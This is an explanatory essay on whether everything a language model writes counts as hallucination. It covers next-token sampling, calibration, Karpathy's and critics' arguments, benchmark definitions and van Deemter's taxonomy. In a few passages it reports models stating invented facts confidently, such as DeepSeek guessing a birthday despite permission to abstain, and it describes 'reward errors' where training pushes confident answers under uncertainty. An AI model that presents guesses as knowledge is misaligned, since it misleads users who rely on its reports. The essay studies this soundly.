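# Is all language model output hallucination?

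## How a language model produces true and false sentences

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. A chatbot asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* will name Charles Darwin. If it is asked for the title of a little-known researcher's dissertation, it may invent one and state it just as confidently. Researchers call the invented title a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence.

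Some researchers and critics reject that usage. They hold that a model writes true and false sentences in the same way, so everything it writes is hallucination, some of which happens to be true. This view is called the all-hallucination thesis. Its opponents prefer a relational definition, one on which an output is a hallucination only if it fails when checked against a stated reference, such as a document the user supplied or the facts of the world. Both camps start from much the same account of how a model produces sentences, and that account is simple enough to follow by hand.

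### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens match whole words, but the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia") splits into three tokens in an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The model never receives the letters as such, and this alone explains some odd mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese company, was asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered "2" or "3", when the correct answer is 1. A model may receive that word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K), which makes its letters harder to count.

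Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. This list of probabilities is the distribution over the next token. After "So long and thanks for", in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program then samples: it draws one token at random, with the odds that the distribution gives, so that "all" comes up 44 times in 100. It adds the drawn token to the text and runs the whole text through the network again, which yields a fresh distribution (with "all" in place, "the" now stands at 0.77). The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, one factor per token:

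P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A program need not roll dice at every step. It can take the most probable token each time, a method known as greedy decoding. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts the methods on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France". Pure sampling continues with "accordion Tuesday gravel", because thousands of very unlikely tokens together hold enough probability to be drawn now and then. Most systems sit somewhere between, and one of the dials is temperature, a number T that divides the network's raw score s for each token before the program turns scores into probabilities:

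P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T), summed over every token v

A temperature below 1 sharpens the probability distribution over next tokens, and a temperature above 1 flattens it, making rare tokens more likely. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a small model at temperature 3 starts by describing a professor on her phone and becomes incoherent within two sentences.

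### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network billions of tokens of text and have it predict each next token. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. The network picks up facts in the process, because associating *A Room of One's Own* with Virginia Woolf helps it predict the end of "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language, with no statement labeled true or false.

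A base model makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity. The reply could reasonably continue a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses. They then train it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to make responses like the preferred one more probable. More recently, they have also rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums.

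Post-training rewards other things besides truth, and its data can be low in quality. Jurafsky and Martin adapt examples from a widely used set of preference pairs. When the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred answer is that in the US all processed foods in bottles are "smoothies". When the question is what malaria is, the preferred answer gives a definition from a public health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is". They add that such data still seem to help as long as the preferred response is better than the rejected one.

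The malaria pair relates to abstention, or declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". An abstention is a string of tokens like any other, so training can raise or lower its probability.

Many current systems also use retrieval. The model writes a search command, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. Retrieval changes the text the model is continuing, often substantially, but the model still predicts tokens in the same loop. Jurafsky and Martin describe question answering, instruction following and training as "all just predicting tokens".

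### Paris and a birthday

Suppose a base model without search receives two openings, "The capital of France is" and "Orla Venstrand was born on". Orla Venstrand is a harbour clerk whose name appears twice in the training text, both times in the minutes of a local meeting and without a date of birth. The names and numbers here are invented, and the lists are much shorter than real ones.

| Next token after "The capital of France is" | Probability | Next token after "Orla Venstrand was born on" | Probability |
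|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.96 | September | 0.10 |
| a | 0.02 | March | 0.09 |
| located | 0.01 | May | 0.09 |
| Lyon | 0.01 | each of the nine other months | 0.08 |

In both cases the program splits the opening into tokens, runs them through the network, gets a probability distribution over the next token and draws from it. For France it very probably draws "Paris". For the clerk it draws, say, "September", adds the word and computes a distribution over days, in which "10" has a probability of 0.04 and each of the other days a little over 0.03. It then draws "10", which makes the output "Orla Venstrand was born on September 10". This sentence is as well formed as the one about Paris.

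That date had a probability of 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, or one in 250. If her real birthday is 2 June, the model had roughly one chance in 380 of producing it. No step in the loop compared either sentence with the world. What differs is the shape of the distribution: sharply peaked for the capital, spread over the whole calendar for the birthday. The reader of the finished sentence sees neither shape. (Whether the network's internal activity also differs between the two cases is a matter for experiment, and researchers have run such experiments.)

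The effect of temperature depends on the shape of the distribution. At temperature 2, the probability of "Paris" falls to about 0.74 and that of "Lyon" rises to nearly 0.08, so the program will occasionally produce a false sentence even though "Paris" is still by far the most likely answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of "Lyon" to about one in ten thousand, but it barely affects the birthday, where "September" moves from 0.10 to 0.12. Greedy decoding would print September 10 on every run, and that date would almost certainly be wrong.

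A peak in the model's probability distribution doesn't guarantee a true sentence either. Large bodies of text repeat misconceptions, and a model trained on them can reproduce a common error with high probability. Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes of false output, calling it "garbage in, garbage out".

The same researchers ran a real version of the birthday case. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They note that large models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in the training data. They also prove that a base model's error rate on birthdays as a whole should be at least about the share of birthdays that appear only once in that data. DeepSeek-V3 guessed despite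 post-training and permission to abstain, so neither is enough by itself to prevent a guess.

Calibration is how closely probabilities like these match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it gave every day of the year a probability of 1/365 as the clerk's birthday, it would be well calibrated, but a date sampled from it would still be wrong 364 times in 365. The probabilities show the model's uncertainty, but a sentence stating the sampled date leaves it out. Kalai and colleagues note that it would sound unnatural for a chatbot to include it by saying it is "1/365 certain" of a date.

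Base models are fairly well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether the probability a model gives to an answer's meaning, however it is worded, matches how often that answer is right. It covered models from four families, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The two nearly always matched when base models answered directly, even for the smallest models. Post-training could break the match. Letting a base model reason step by step before answering could also break it, by leaving the model underconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses instructions and responses. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but calibration error, the typical gap between probability and success rate, rose by 13.1%. The assistants that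 the public uses are therefore somewhat better at answering than their base models, but their probabilities are a worse guide to when they are wrong.

### Three claims that often travel together

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared a model's output to a dream that the prompt starts. Most of these dreams are useful, in his account, and people call one a "hallucination" only when it contains something false.

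The post makes the factual claim that true and false outputs come from the same generative process (the one-process claim). It then proposes that, because the process is shared, the word "hallucination" should cover all output (the all-hallucination thesis). Other writers add that hallucination can never be eliminated. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributes this view to OpenAI and gives as the reason that training aims at the likely next word, not at truth. However, OpenAI lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception on its own page, saying that a model can abstain when uncertain.

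Neither the one-process claim nor the all-hallucination thesis implies the other. Jurafsky and Martin describe every use of a language model as token prediction, and a few pages later they define hallucinating as generating factually incorrect text. They accept something very close to the one-process claim and, without contradiction, keep the narrower use of the word. A critic might instead reject the one-process claim but call all output hallucination because a program without senses has no contact with the things it writes about. That reason would still hold if researchers found that the network produces recalled facts and invented ones in quite different ways.

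Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends on its definition. If every output counts as hallucination, only a model that produces no output can avoid it. This definition doesn't determine how many false statements a model must make, so someone who accepts it could consistently expect engineers to eliminate false statements one day. Someone who counts only false or unsupported statements as hallucination, and thinks a separate mechanism produces them, could consistently expect a few to remain forever. The claim that one process produces both true and false statements doesn't settle the question either. Kalai and colleagues treat both as draws from a single distribution, but argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As an example of a system that never hallucinates, they describe one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator,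 and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

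## The argument that all output is hallucination

Karpathy's December 2023 post, reproduced in full in a forum thread titled *Fake news*, places search engines and language models at opposite ends of a scale. The search engine he describes returns, word for word, the document in its database most similar to the prompt. He calls this "0% dreaming" and says it has a "creativity problem" because it never responds with anything new. He describes a language model as "100% dreaming" and says it has the hallucination problem.

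The scale measures how much of an answer the machine composes rather than copies, regardless of whether the answer is true. A search engine that returns a document full of errors is still at 0%, and a language model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" is still at 100%, because it builds the sentence token by token. This is why Karpathy says that a false answer "looks like a bug" even though the model is only doing what it always does.

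The second half of the post narrows the claim. Karpathy distinguishes the bare model from an "LLM Assistant", a product such as ChatGPT that combines a model with other software. He was working on a personal assistant at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*. He grants that people who complain about hallucination mean they don't want the assistant to do it. His suggested remedies include using retrieval to ground the output in real data, comparing several answers to one question, having the system verify its own draft, reading uncertainty from the model's internal activity, and giving the system tools. He concludes that the model has no hallucination problem but the assistant does, "and we should fix it".

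Karpathy therefore uses the word in two senses, for everything a model writes and for the false things a product tells its users. Many readers have probably seen only the first, because Willison's quotation ends before Karpathy mentions the assistant. The person who posted the full text introduced it as a reminder that hallucinations are "inevitable in LLMs", but Karpathy didn't claim that a product must keep making things up.

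### The critics' version

A technology critic who publishes as tante argues for the same thesis from the ordinary meaning of "hallucination." In *It's all hallucinations*, tante defines a hallucination as a perception with no stimulus behind it, such as feeling a touch on the arm when nothing touched it. A language model has no sensors, so tante concludes that everything it generates is a hallucination, though some of it may "accidentally" be true. Hidde de Vries, a web accessibility specialist, repeats that line on his blog.

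This reason differs from Karpathy's. For example, a model that receives pictures from a camera has something like a stimulus. That weakens tante's reason but not Karpathy's, because the model still composes its description of the picture.

Oliver Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, proposes the broad usage more tentatively. He writes that it "might be better" to call everything GPT does a hallucination, because not hallucinating would involve checking a statement against some outside perception, which the models lack. As an example, he asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". It answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The part before the colon was correct, but the model made up the rest, which happens to be the title of someone else's paper on evolution,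 and presented both parts in the same confident style.

jcuenod (2025), in *Hallucinations*, compares telling a friend about a holiday at the beach with telling the friend about a holiday on the moon. A person would usually remember the first and make up the second, but jcuenod writes that for a language model the two involve "precisely the same process".

Andrew Glassner argues in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always* that chatbots produce every word in the same way and have no mechanism that determines whether a word refers to anything that exists. He mainly objects to press coverage and advertising that imply that chatbots make things up only sometimes. He accepts the technical use of "hallucination", which he traces to a time when training sets were small enough for developers to know what was in them. If a chatbot for a corner grocery listed "Upright Harold" among its apples, the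 developer could search the data, find no such apple and call the name a hallucination.

*On Chat AI and BS*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, compares a language model to a person who constantly hallucinates oases in the desert, "except sometimes there happen to be oases there". The column also considers other words and rejects them. It rejects "fabricate" because the model fabricates its true answers too, and "lie" because the model has no intent to deceive. It rejects "mistake" because if a student answers a true-false test by flipping a coin, it would be misleading to tell her that she made a mistake on question 7.

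The comparisons to a coin and to oases suit a question about an obscure clerk's birthday much better than one about the capital of France. A coin has no connection with the subject of the test, whereas a model's probabilities come from text that people wrote, mostly about real things. The columnist recognizes this and says it is "no accident" that most output is true. Even *Don Quixote* contains a real country and real windmills, and such facts affect which words occur together. On that explanation, tante's word "accidentally" is mostly wrong. The model gives "Paris" a high probability because people have often written that it is the capital of France, though no step in the model confirms that it is.

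### Researchers on the same ground

In *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*, Johnson and Hyland-Wood (2024) argue that calling an output a hallucination is a subjective judgment that the reader makes after the fact. They say nobody can meaningfully separate one output from another "because there is no algorithm for truth". Read literally, this is too strong, since a program can check a sum, for example. But no one has a general procedure for determining whether any given sentence is true. Johnson and Hyland-Wood also reject the word "hallucination" and prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth.

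Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They call hallucination a "structural outcome" of four mechanisms, none of which compares a sentence with the facts. The model must always add another token. Self-attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, favors coherent text. Pretraining rewards resemblance to human writing, and post-training rewards complete answers and penalizes hesitation.

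Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of a user who tells a model that Aristotle learned about the heavens from Galileo, who lived some nineteen centuries later, and asks how this shaped Aristotle's philosophy. A model may accept the premise and explain the influence, although it often gives both men's correct dates when asked directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current frontier models are less likely to make this mistake. They attribute the improvement to filters that catch obvious errors but leave the underlying design unchanged. They also claim that a model cannot abstain, although it can produce the tokens of "I don't know".

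Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, writes in *Humans versus Machines* that everything a model outputs, "true or false", comes from the same statistical reconstruction of likely words, and that the model never checks its facts. He adds that this process would produce some errors even with perfect training data, because the mechanism that lets the model generalize also causes errors. Yet he uses "hallucinations" only for the errors, not for all output.

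Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls the way language models generate text "approximate retrieval". In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) contrasts databases, which retrieve data exactly, with language models, which reconstruct a completion word by word. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, he said that there is "no way to guarantee the factuality of what is generated". This claim is weaker than the thesis that all output is hallucination, because even if a process can't guarantee truth, its successes and failures might still deserve different names.

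### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full, but their statements fit together as follows.

1. A language model produces its true and its false sentences by one process.
2. No step in that process checks a sentence against the world.
3. The verdict "true" or "false" therefore comes from outside, from whoever checks the sentence afterwards.
4. A word for a kind of output should follow how the model makes the output, and not a verdict that someone reaches later.

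It follows that one word should cover everything a model writes.

Premise 2 accurately describes the loop that picks each token, but some writers extend it to the purpose of the whole system. CASMI's *the hallucination problem a feature not a bug*, a page from a machine-safety center at Northwestern University, says language models "are just not designed to tell the truth" and compares them to skilled copywriters who don't know the details of the client's project. Russ Abbott, in a reply to Kalai and colleagues, argues that their proposal to penalize confident errors is inconsistent with the goal of training, which is fluent language. But developers choose that goal, and they already change it in post-training when they reward correct answers to math problems. They can therefore train an assistant partly for accuracy, whatever the purpose of its base model.

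*The Wrong Word Is Doing the Damage*, an essay in the Substack newsletter singulargrit, accepts the first three premises but argues that they describe one design, and that a different design would break the symmetry. A system could check each claim the model produces against a source or a proof and report the result separately from the sentence. Like Karpathy's distinction between model and assistant, this implies that the argument is strongest for a bare model and weakens as developers add checks around it.

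Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. Marcus accepts that all output comes from the same process but not that it must all have the same name. Ackermann and Emanuilov define hallucination as the generation of fluent but ungrounded continuations, which leaves room for grounded ones. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) rejects premise 4 most explicitly. It grants that both human minds and language models generate content before the facts settle whether it is correct, so "the central issue is not generation itself". It separates output that rests on evidence (a document, a computation, a citation) from output that rests only on what the model learned in training. It treats both kinds as necessary and says the failure occurs when a model presents the second as if it were the first. A made-up birthday for the clerk would be harmless in a short story but a failure in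 a biography, even if the tokens were identical.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that one word should cover all output. Choosing "hallucination" as that word requires a further reason, such as tante's point about the missing stimulus. The KMWorld columnist also argues that a hallucination is an experience a person takes to be real, so the word suits a falsehood stated in earnest. Other writers start from much the same premises and choose other words.

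| Writer | One process | No check on truth | Verdict comes from outside | Word for all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, in *Fake news* | yes | implied | yes | "hallucination" for the model, not for the assistant |
| tante, in *It's all hallucinations* | yes | yes | implied | "hallucination" |
| KMWorld | yes | yes | implied | "hallucination" |
| Bown | implied | yes | yes | "hallucination", tentatively |
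| Glassner | yes | yes | not discussed | "hallucination", but he accepts a narrower technical use |
| Johnson and Hyland-Wood | yes | yes | yes | "bullshit" |
| singulargrit | yes | yes | yes | "uncalibrated" |
| Marcus | yes | yes | not discussed | none; "hallucinations" are the errors |
| Ackermann and Emanuilov | implied | yes | not discussed | none; hallucinations are the ungrounded continuations |

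Singulargrit's essay argues that token probabilities attach to wordings, not claims, since "Paris" and "the capital of France" can express the same answer with very different probabilities. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models are fairly well calibrated even over meanings, so Singulargrit's word "uncalibrated" fits assistants better than it fits language models in general.

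Whether the first three premises give any support to the fourth is a question of logic that needs separate treatment.

### Praise and blame from the same premises

Karpathy meant the thesis as praise, and called hallucination the language model's "greatest feature". Fowler (2025) reports in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* that the technologist Rebecca Parsons has long held that a language model produces only hallucinations, some of which people find useful. Kambhampati told Scientific American that all computer-generated creativity "is hallucination, to some extent".

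Glassner and Bown both suspect that the industry benefits from how people use the word, but from opposite uses. Glassner thinks the narrow sense protects companies because it makes a constant condition sound like an occasional lapse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had defended hallucinations as a sign of GPT's creativity, and Bown replies that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong. He divides creative work into generating ideas and evaluating them, and argues that with GPT the user must do the final evaluation. One of his examples is a supermarket app that suggested original recipes from the contents of a customer's basket, including an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced chlorine gas.

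The app was meant to produce new recipes, and this one was certainly new. Karpathy and Bown could describe how the app produced it in the same terms and still disagree about whether to celebrate the process, because that depends on the task and on whether anyone checks the result. Kambhampati takes both sides. He considers language models wonderful generators of ideas, but wants human or automatic verifiers to check their output.

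### Whether the word still distinguishes anything

A commenter in an online discussion of the work by Kalai and colleagues objected that saying models only ever hallucinate "collapses the distinction", makes the term pointless and ignores the fact that some models hallucinate much less than others. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 factual questions, and one gives 300 false answers while the other gives 30. Both hallucinated 1,000 times under the all-hallucination thesis.

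The word "hallucination" can become useless even when its meaning is widened much less than the thesis widens it. The digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, complains that it once meant material made up out of nothing and became worthless when people applied it to any error or imperfect summary. In the case he discusses, the model had correctly summarized web pages that were wrong. Someone trying to fix that answer needs to know that the pages were at fault, and calling the answer a hallucination in the wider sense doesn't identify that cause. The thesis also applies the word to answers that need no fixing.

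People who hold that all output is hallucination can still distinguish false output from true by adding an adjective. The KMWorld columnist writes of "false hallucinations". The newsletter essay *hallucinations are fine actually* adopts Karpathy's view and, a paragraph later, discusses progress in reducing "factually incorrect" hallucinations, using figures from the AI company Vectara. So the thesis doesn't prevent anyone from saying that one model errs less than another. But only the adjective in "false hallucination" marks the error, so "false statement" would do just as well.

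The better reply is that the thesis was not meant for counting. tante wants the word to "illustrate the quality of all output", so that people understand where they can use these systems and where they shouldn't. Glassner gives the example of telling someone that he sometimes eats pancakes. The listener will assume that he eats other things too, and will be badly misled if he doesn't. In the same way, saying that "chatbots sometimes hallucinate" suggests that the rest of the time they do something more reliable than predicting words.

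Singulargrit applies this to people who have to write rules. A judge who hears that a system "sometimes hallucinates" will assume it is usually reliable and try to reduce the number of errors, when requiring the system to report its uncertainty would be more useful. Singulargrit supports this with an invented example. One system makes 100 claims, all in the same tone, and gets 90 right. Another gets 60 right but flags the 40 that are wrong. A user who must be certain has to check all 100 claims from the first system but only 40 from the second. Singulargrit admits that perfect flagging is unrealistic, but the example shows why a low error rate needn't reduce a careful reader's work. For a reader who can tolerate one error in ten, however, the error rate is what matters, and someone who calls all output hallucination can't report that rate without the adjective.

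The thesis can still serve as a warning. Fowler draws from Parsons's view the advice to ask a model the same question more than once, and at least three times when the answer is a number, because the spread of the answers is informative. This would often work for the clerk's birthday, because repeated samples would give many different dates. Comparing answers from different models works less well. Johnson and Hyland-Wood found that the same prompts drew quite similar hallucinations from two versions of ChatGPT, Llama 3, Claude and Gemini, though they had expected different models to invent different things. They suspect that the models hallucinate alike because their designs and training data are similar. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

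Neither tante nor Glassner offers any study of how people interpret the warning that everything is hallucination. Readers might check answers more carefully, or might conclude that the true ones are worthless too. For people without a technical background, one of Glassner's readers suggests the milder advice to treat every output as a "hypothesis" or a "guess". That advice also calls for checking all output, and it lets "hallucination" refer only to the answers that fail the check.

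## Hallucination defined as a mismatch with a source or with the facts

Anyone who reserves the word "hallucination" for answers that fail a check has to say what the answers are checked against. On a relational definition, the word describes how an output relates to a reference, much as "late" describes how a train relates to its timetable. Two trains with identical engines can run on the same track, and only one of them may be late. People who hold this view can therefore accept that one process produces all of a model's output and still deny that a word for an output has to depend on how the model produced it.

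### Four things to check against

In research on automatic summarization, hallucinations are identified by checking a summary against the supplied document. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, some written by journalists and the rest by four neural systems. A summary contained a hallucination if any part of it was unsupported by the article. The hallucination was intrinsic if it garbled material from the article, and extrinsic if it added something that wasn't there. More than 70% of the summaries had one kind or the other. In one example, a system added the year 2016 to a story about a London mayoral election. The year is correct, though the rest of the summary is not, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions it.

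Maynez and colleagues also used the word in something close to Karpathy's sense three years earlier, writing that open-ended generation, such as storytelling, "requires the model to hallucinate text". The two uses are compatible because a story has no source document for the text to contradict.

Estimates of how many of these additions are true depend on how researchers count them. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries and found 441 true additions and 421 that were false or impossible to confirm. One of the true additions changed the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which most readers would find helpful. Cao and colleagues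 judged each item separately, while Maynez's annotators often marked an entire summary as hallucinated if it missed the article's point. The two groups also tested different systems.

If outputs are judged against the facts, "2016" and Mr Juncker's title are not hallucinations. Most people use the word this way, but no evaluator has a complete record of the facts, so a benchmark, or standard test, usually compares outputs with a stored answer. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, defines hallucination as content unsupported "relative to the reference", which is an answer or summary that people have verified. If the stored answer is wrong, a correct output fails. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect stored answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used test.

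Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factual error. They call an output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or with the user's input. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says, after the 2024 Paris games, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is false but consistent with the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. Their definition also excludes any misconception that some part of the training data supports. They do count a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist.

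Outsiders seldom know what is in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues build questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most leading models have trained on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, object that an answer can contradict a Wikipedia article and still agree with another page in the training data. They ask models to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looks up and reads the source. A claim fails if the source can't be found or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. About 30% of claims failed in the best setup they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, and about 60% failed when the same model had no search. Checking citations makes the test practical, but it also changes what the test measures, since a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination.

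The last possible reference is the model's own knowledge. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) divides factually wrong answers into those where the model lacks the right answer in its parameters and those where it has the right answer but gives a wrong one anyway. The second kind appeared in every model and dataset studied. Using this reference requires a way to find out what a model knows, which is itself a research question.

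### One sentence, four verdicts

Suppose again that Orla Venstrand is our invented clerk, and that the minutes in the training data twice describe her as the harbour clerk. The model has retained this and gives that answer every time it is asked about her job without a document. A user now pastes in a staff list that wrongly gives her job as harbour master and asks what her job is according to the list. The model replies, "Orla Venstrand is the harbour clerk." It gives this reply on Monday, when she holds the job, and again on Friday, when she has retired.

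| Reference | Monday (the sentence is true) | Friday (the sentence is false) |
|---|---|---|
| The staff list | hallucination | hallucination |
| The facts of the world | not a hallucination | hallucination |
| The training data | not a hallucination | not a hallucination |
| The model's own knowledge | not a hallucination | not a hallucination |

Monday's sentence is a hallucination when checked against the list, even though it is true. Friday's sentence is false, but it matches the training data and the model's own knowledge, so it is not a hallucination by either of those standards. The model did the same thing on both days, so examining the model alone could not explain why the result in the second row changed.

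The last two rows can also differ. If the model had not retained the minutes and had produced "harbour clerk" by chance, the sentence would still agree with the training data, but nothing the model had retained would support it.

### The unified definition

In December 2025, a group of researchers proposed a definition meant to cover all the earlier ones. They define hallucination as inaccurate world modeling that the user can observe, and they require anyone who uses the word to specify several things first.

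1. The reference world, W, settles what is true for the task. It might be a document, a database, a web page or the position on a chessboard.
2. The view function, V, determines which part of W the model gets to see for a given input x.
3. The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when two disagree, for example "the document overrides memory".
4. The truth function, T, takes a single claim c and returns true, false or unknown, given W and P.

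The evaluator then breaks the output y into a set of separate claims, C(y), and applies one rule:

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

In the clerk's case, W contains the staff list and the facts about the harbour, and the view is the list in the prompt. The output makes a single claim. If the policy is that the list overrides everything else, T returns "false" on both days, so the model has hallucinated both times. If the facts override the list, the same reply is not a hallucination on Monday.

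Much of the disagreement about hallucination is about the policy P. Bang and colleagues describe a user who supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris". They call this a hallucination, though a reader who cares about the facts would call it a correction. The unified definition requires each of them to state whether the document or the facts take priority, but it doesn't settle which of them is right.

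The view function V doesn't affect the final test, because T depends only on W and P, so a model can hallucinate about something it couldn't have seen. V does matter when choosing a remedy. Retrieval can supply a fact the model never saw, but more documents may not help if the model contradicted a fact in its prompt.

The definition is harder to apply when a claim's value is "unknown". If the staff list had left out Venstrand's job, the claim would be neither true nor false by the list alone, and the rule covers only false claims. The same is true of "2016" in the election summary. To include the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues counted, an evaluator has to treat whatever the document doesn't support as false. The definition can reproduce the older ones only if the evaluator makes this choice, and its proposers acknowledge that unknown and hedged claims may need their own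 rules.

They acknowledge other limits too. Someone has to decide how to break an output into claims, and no complete reference world exists for open-ended questions. An evaluator must settle for something bounded, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, and then the test measures consistency with that copy, not truth. The definition works best where a program can check every claim. In chess, for example, the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move is plainly false if a pawn stands in the way. (The impossibility proofs also use fully specified worlds, though for a different purpose.)

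### Planning errors and reward errors

The proposers don't want "hallucination" to cover every failure. In one of their examples, an AI agent has to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent says it will now click "Submit", it has hallucinated, because its output implies a button that doesn't exist. If it described both buttons correctly but then clicked "Cancel", it would have made a planning error, because only its choice of button was wrong.

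In a reward error, the model may be uncertain, but training has taught it to answer confidently anyway. Distinguishing these errors matters because they need different fixes. An agent that misreads the page needs better information or a better internal picture of the page, one that plans badly needs practice at choosing actions, and one that answers confidently when uncertain needs different rewards. Teaching an agent to express doubt could stop it from asserting that the button exists, but wouldn't enable it to complete the payment.

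The rule can separate the planning error from the others, because the agent's claims in that case are all true, but it can't separate the reward error. Suppose one model has a wrong date for the clerk's birthday stored in its parameters, and another has no date and bluffs. If both print "September 10", T returns "false" for both, so both have hallucinated under the rule, yet the verbal definition covers only the first. The proposers even say that a model with an excellent internal picture of a chess game could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it sees only part of the board, which is hard to reconcile with defining hallucination as an inaccurate picture. The rule is a good test of outputs, but the claim about world modeling is about causes, so it needs evidence from inside the model.

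Fan and colleagues regard "1+1=3" as faulty reasoning rather than hallucination. Under the unified rule, it would be a hallucination because it is false when arithmetic is the reference world.

### Van Deemter's criticism

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Kees van Deemter (2024), a computer scientist at Utrecht University, doubts that the field has a satisfactory definition even for simple tasks. He starts with programs that turn structured data into sentences. His example input contains three facts about a place: it is a restaurant, it serves Italian food, and its prices are low. He then asks how existing schemes would classify various outputs.

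Dušek and Kasner classify an output as containing a hallucination if it doesn't follow from the input, and an omission if the input doesn't follow from the output. Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Van Deemter proposes applying the "follows from" test in both directions and then asking whether input and output contradict each other.

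| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an Italian restaurant" | omission | no category | too weak |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | too strong |
| "a veggie restaurant" | both | extrinsic | independent of the input |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | both | intrinsic | contradicts the input |

Each of the two older schemes groups together errors that could do different kinds of harm. Dušek and Kasner's doesn't distinguish the last two rows, and Ji and colleagues' doesn't distinguish the middle two. Van Deemter's scheme separates all four. Further subdivisions identify sentences that are empty ("Italian or not") or contradict themselves ("a veggie steak restaurant").

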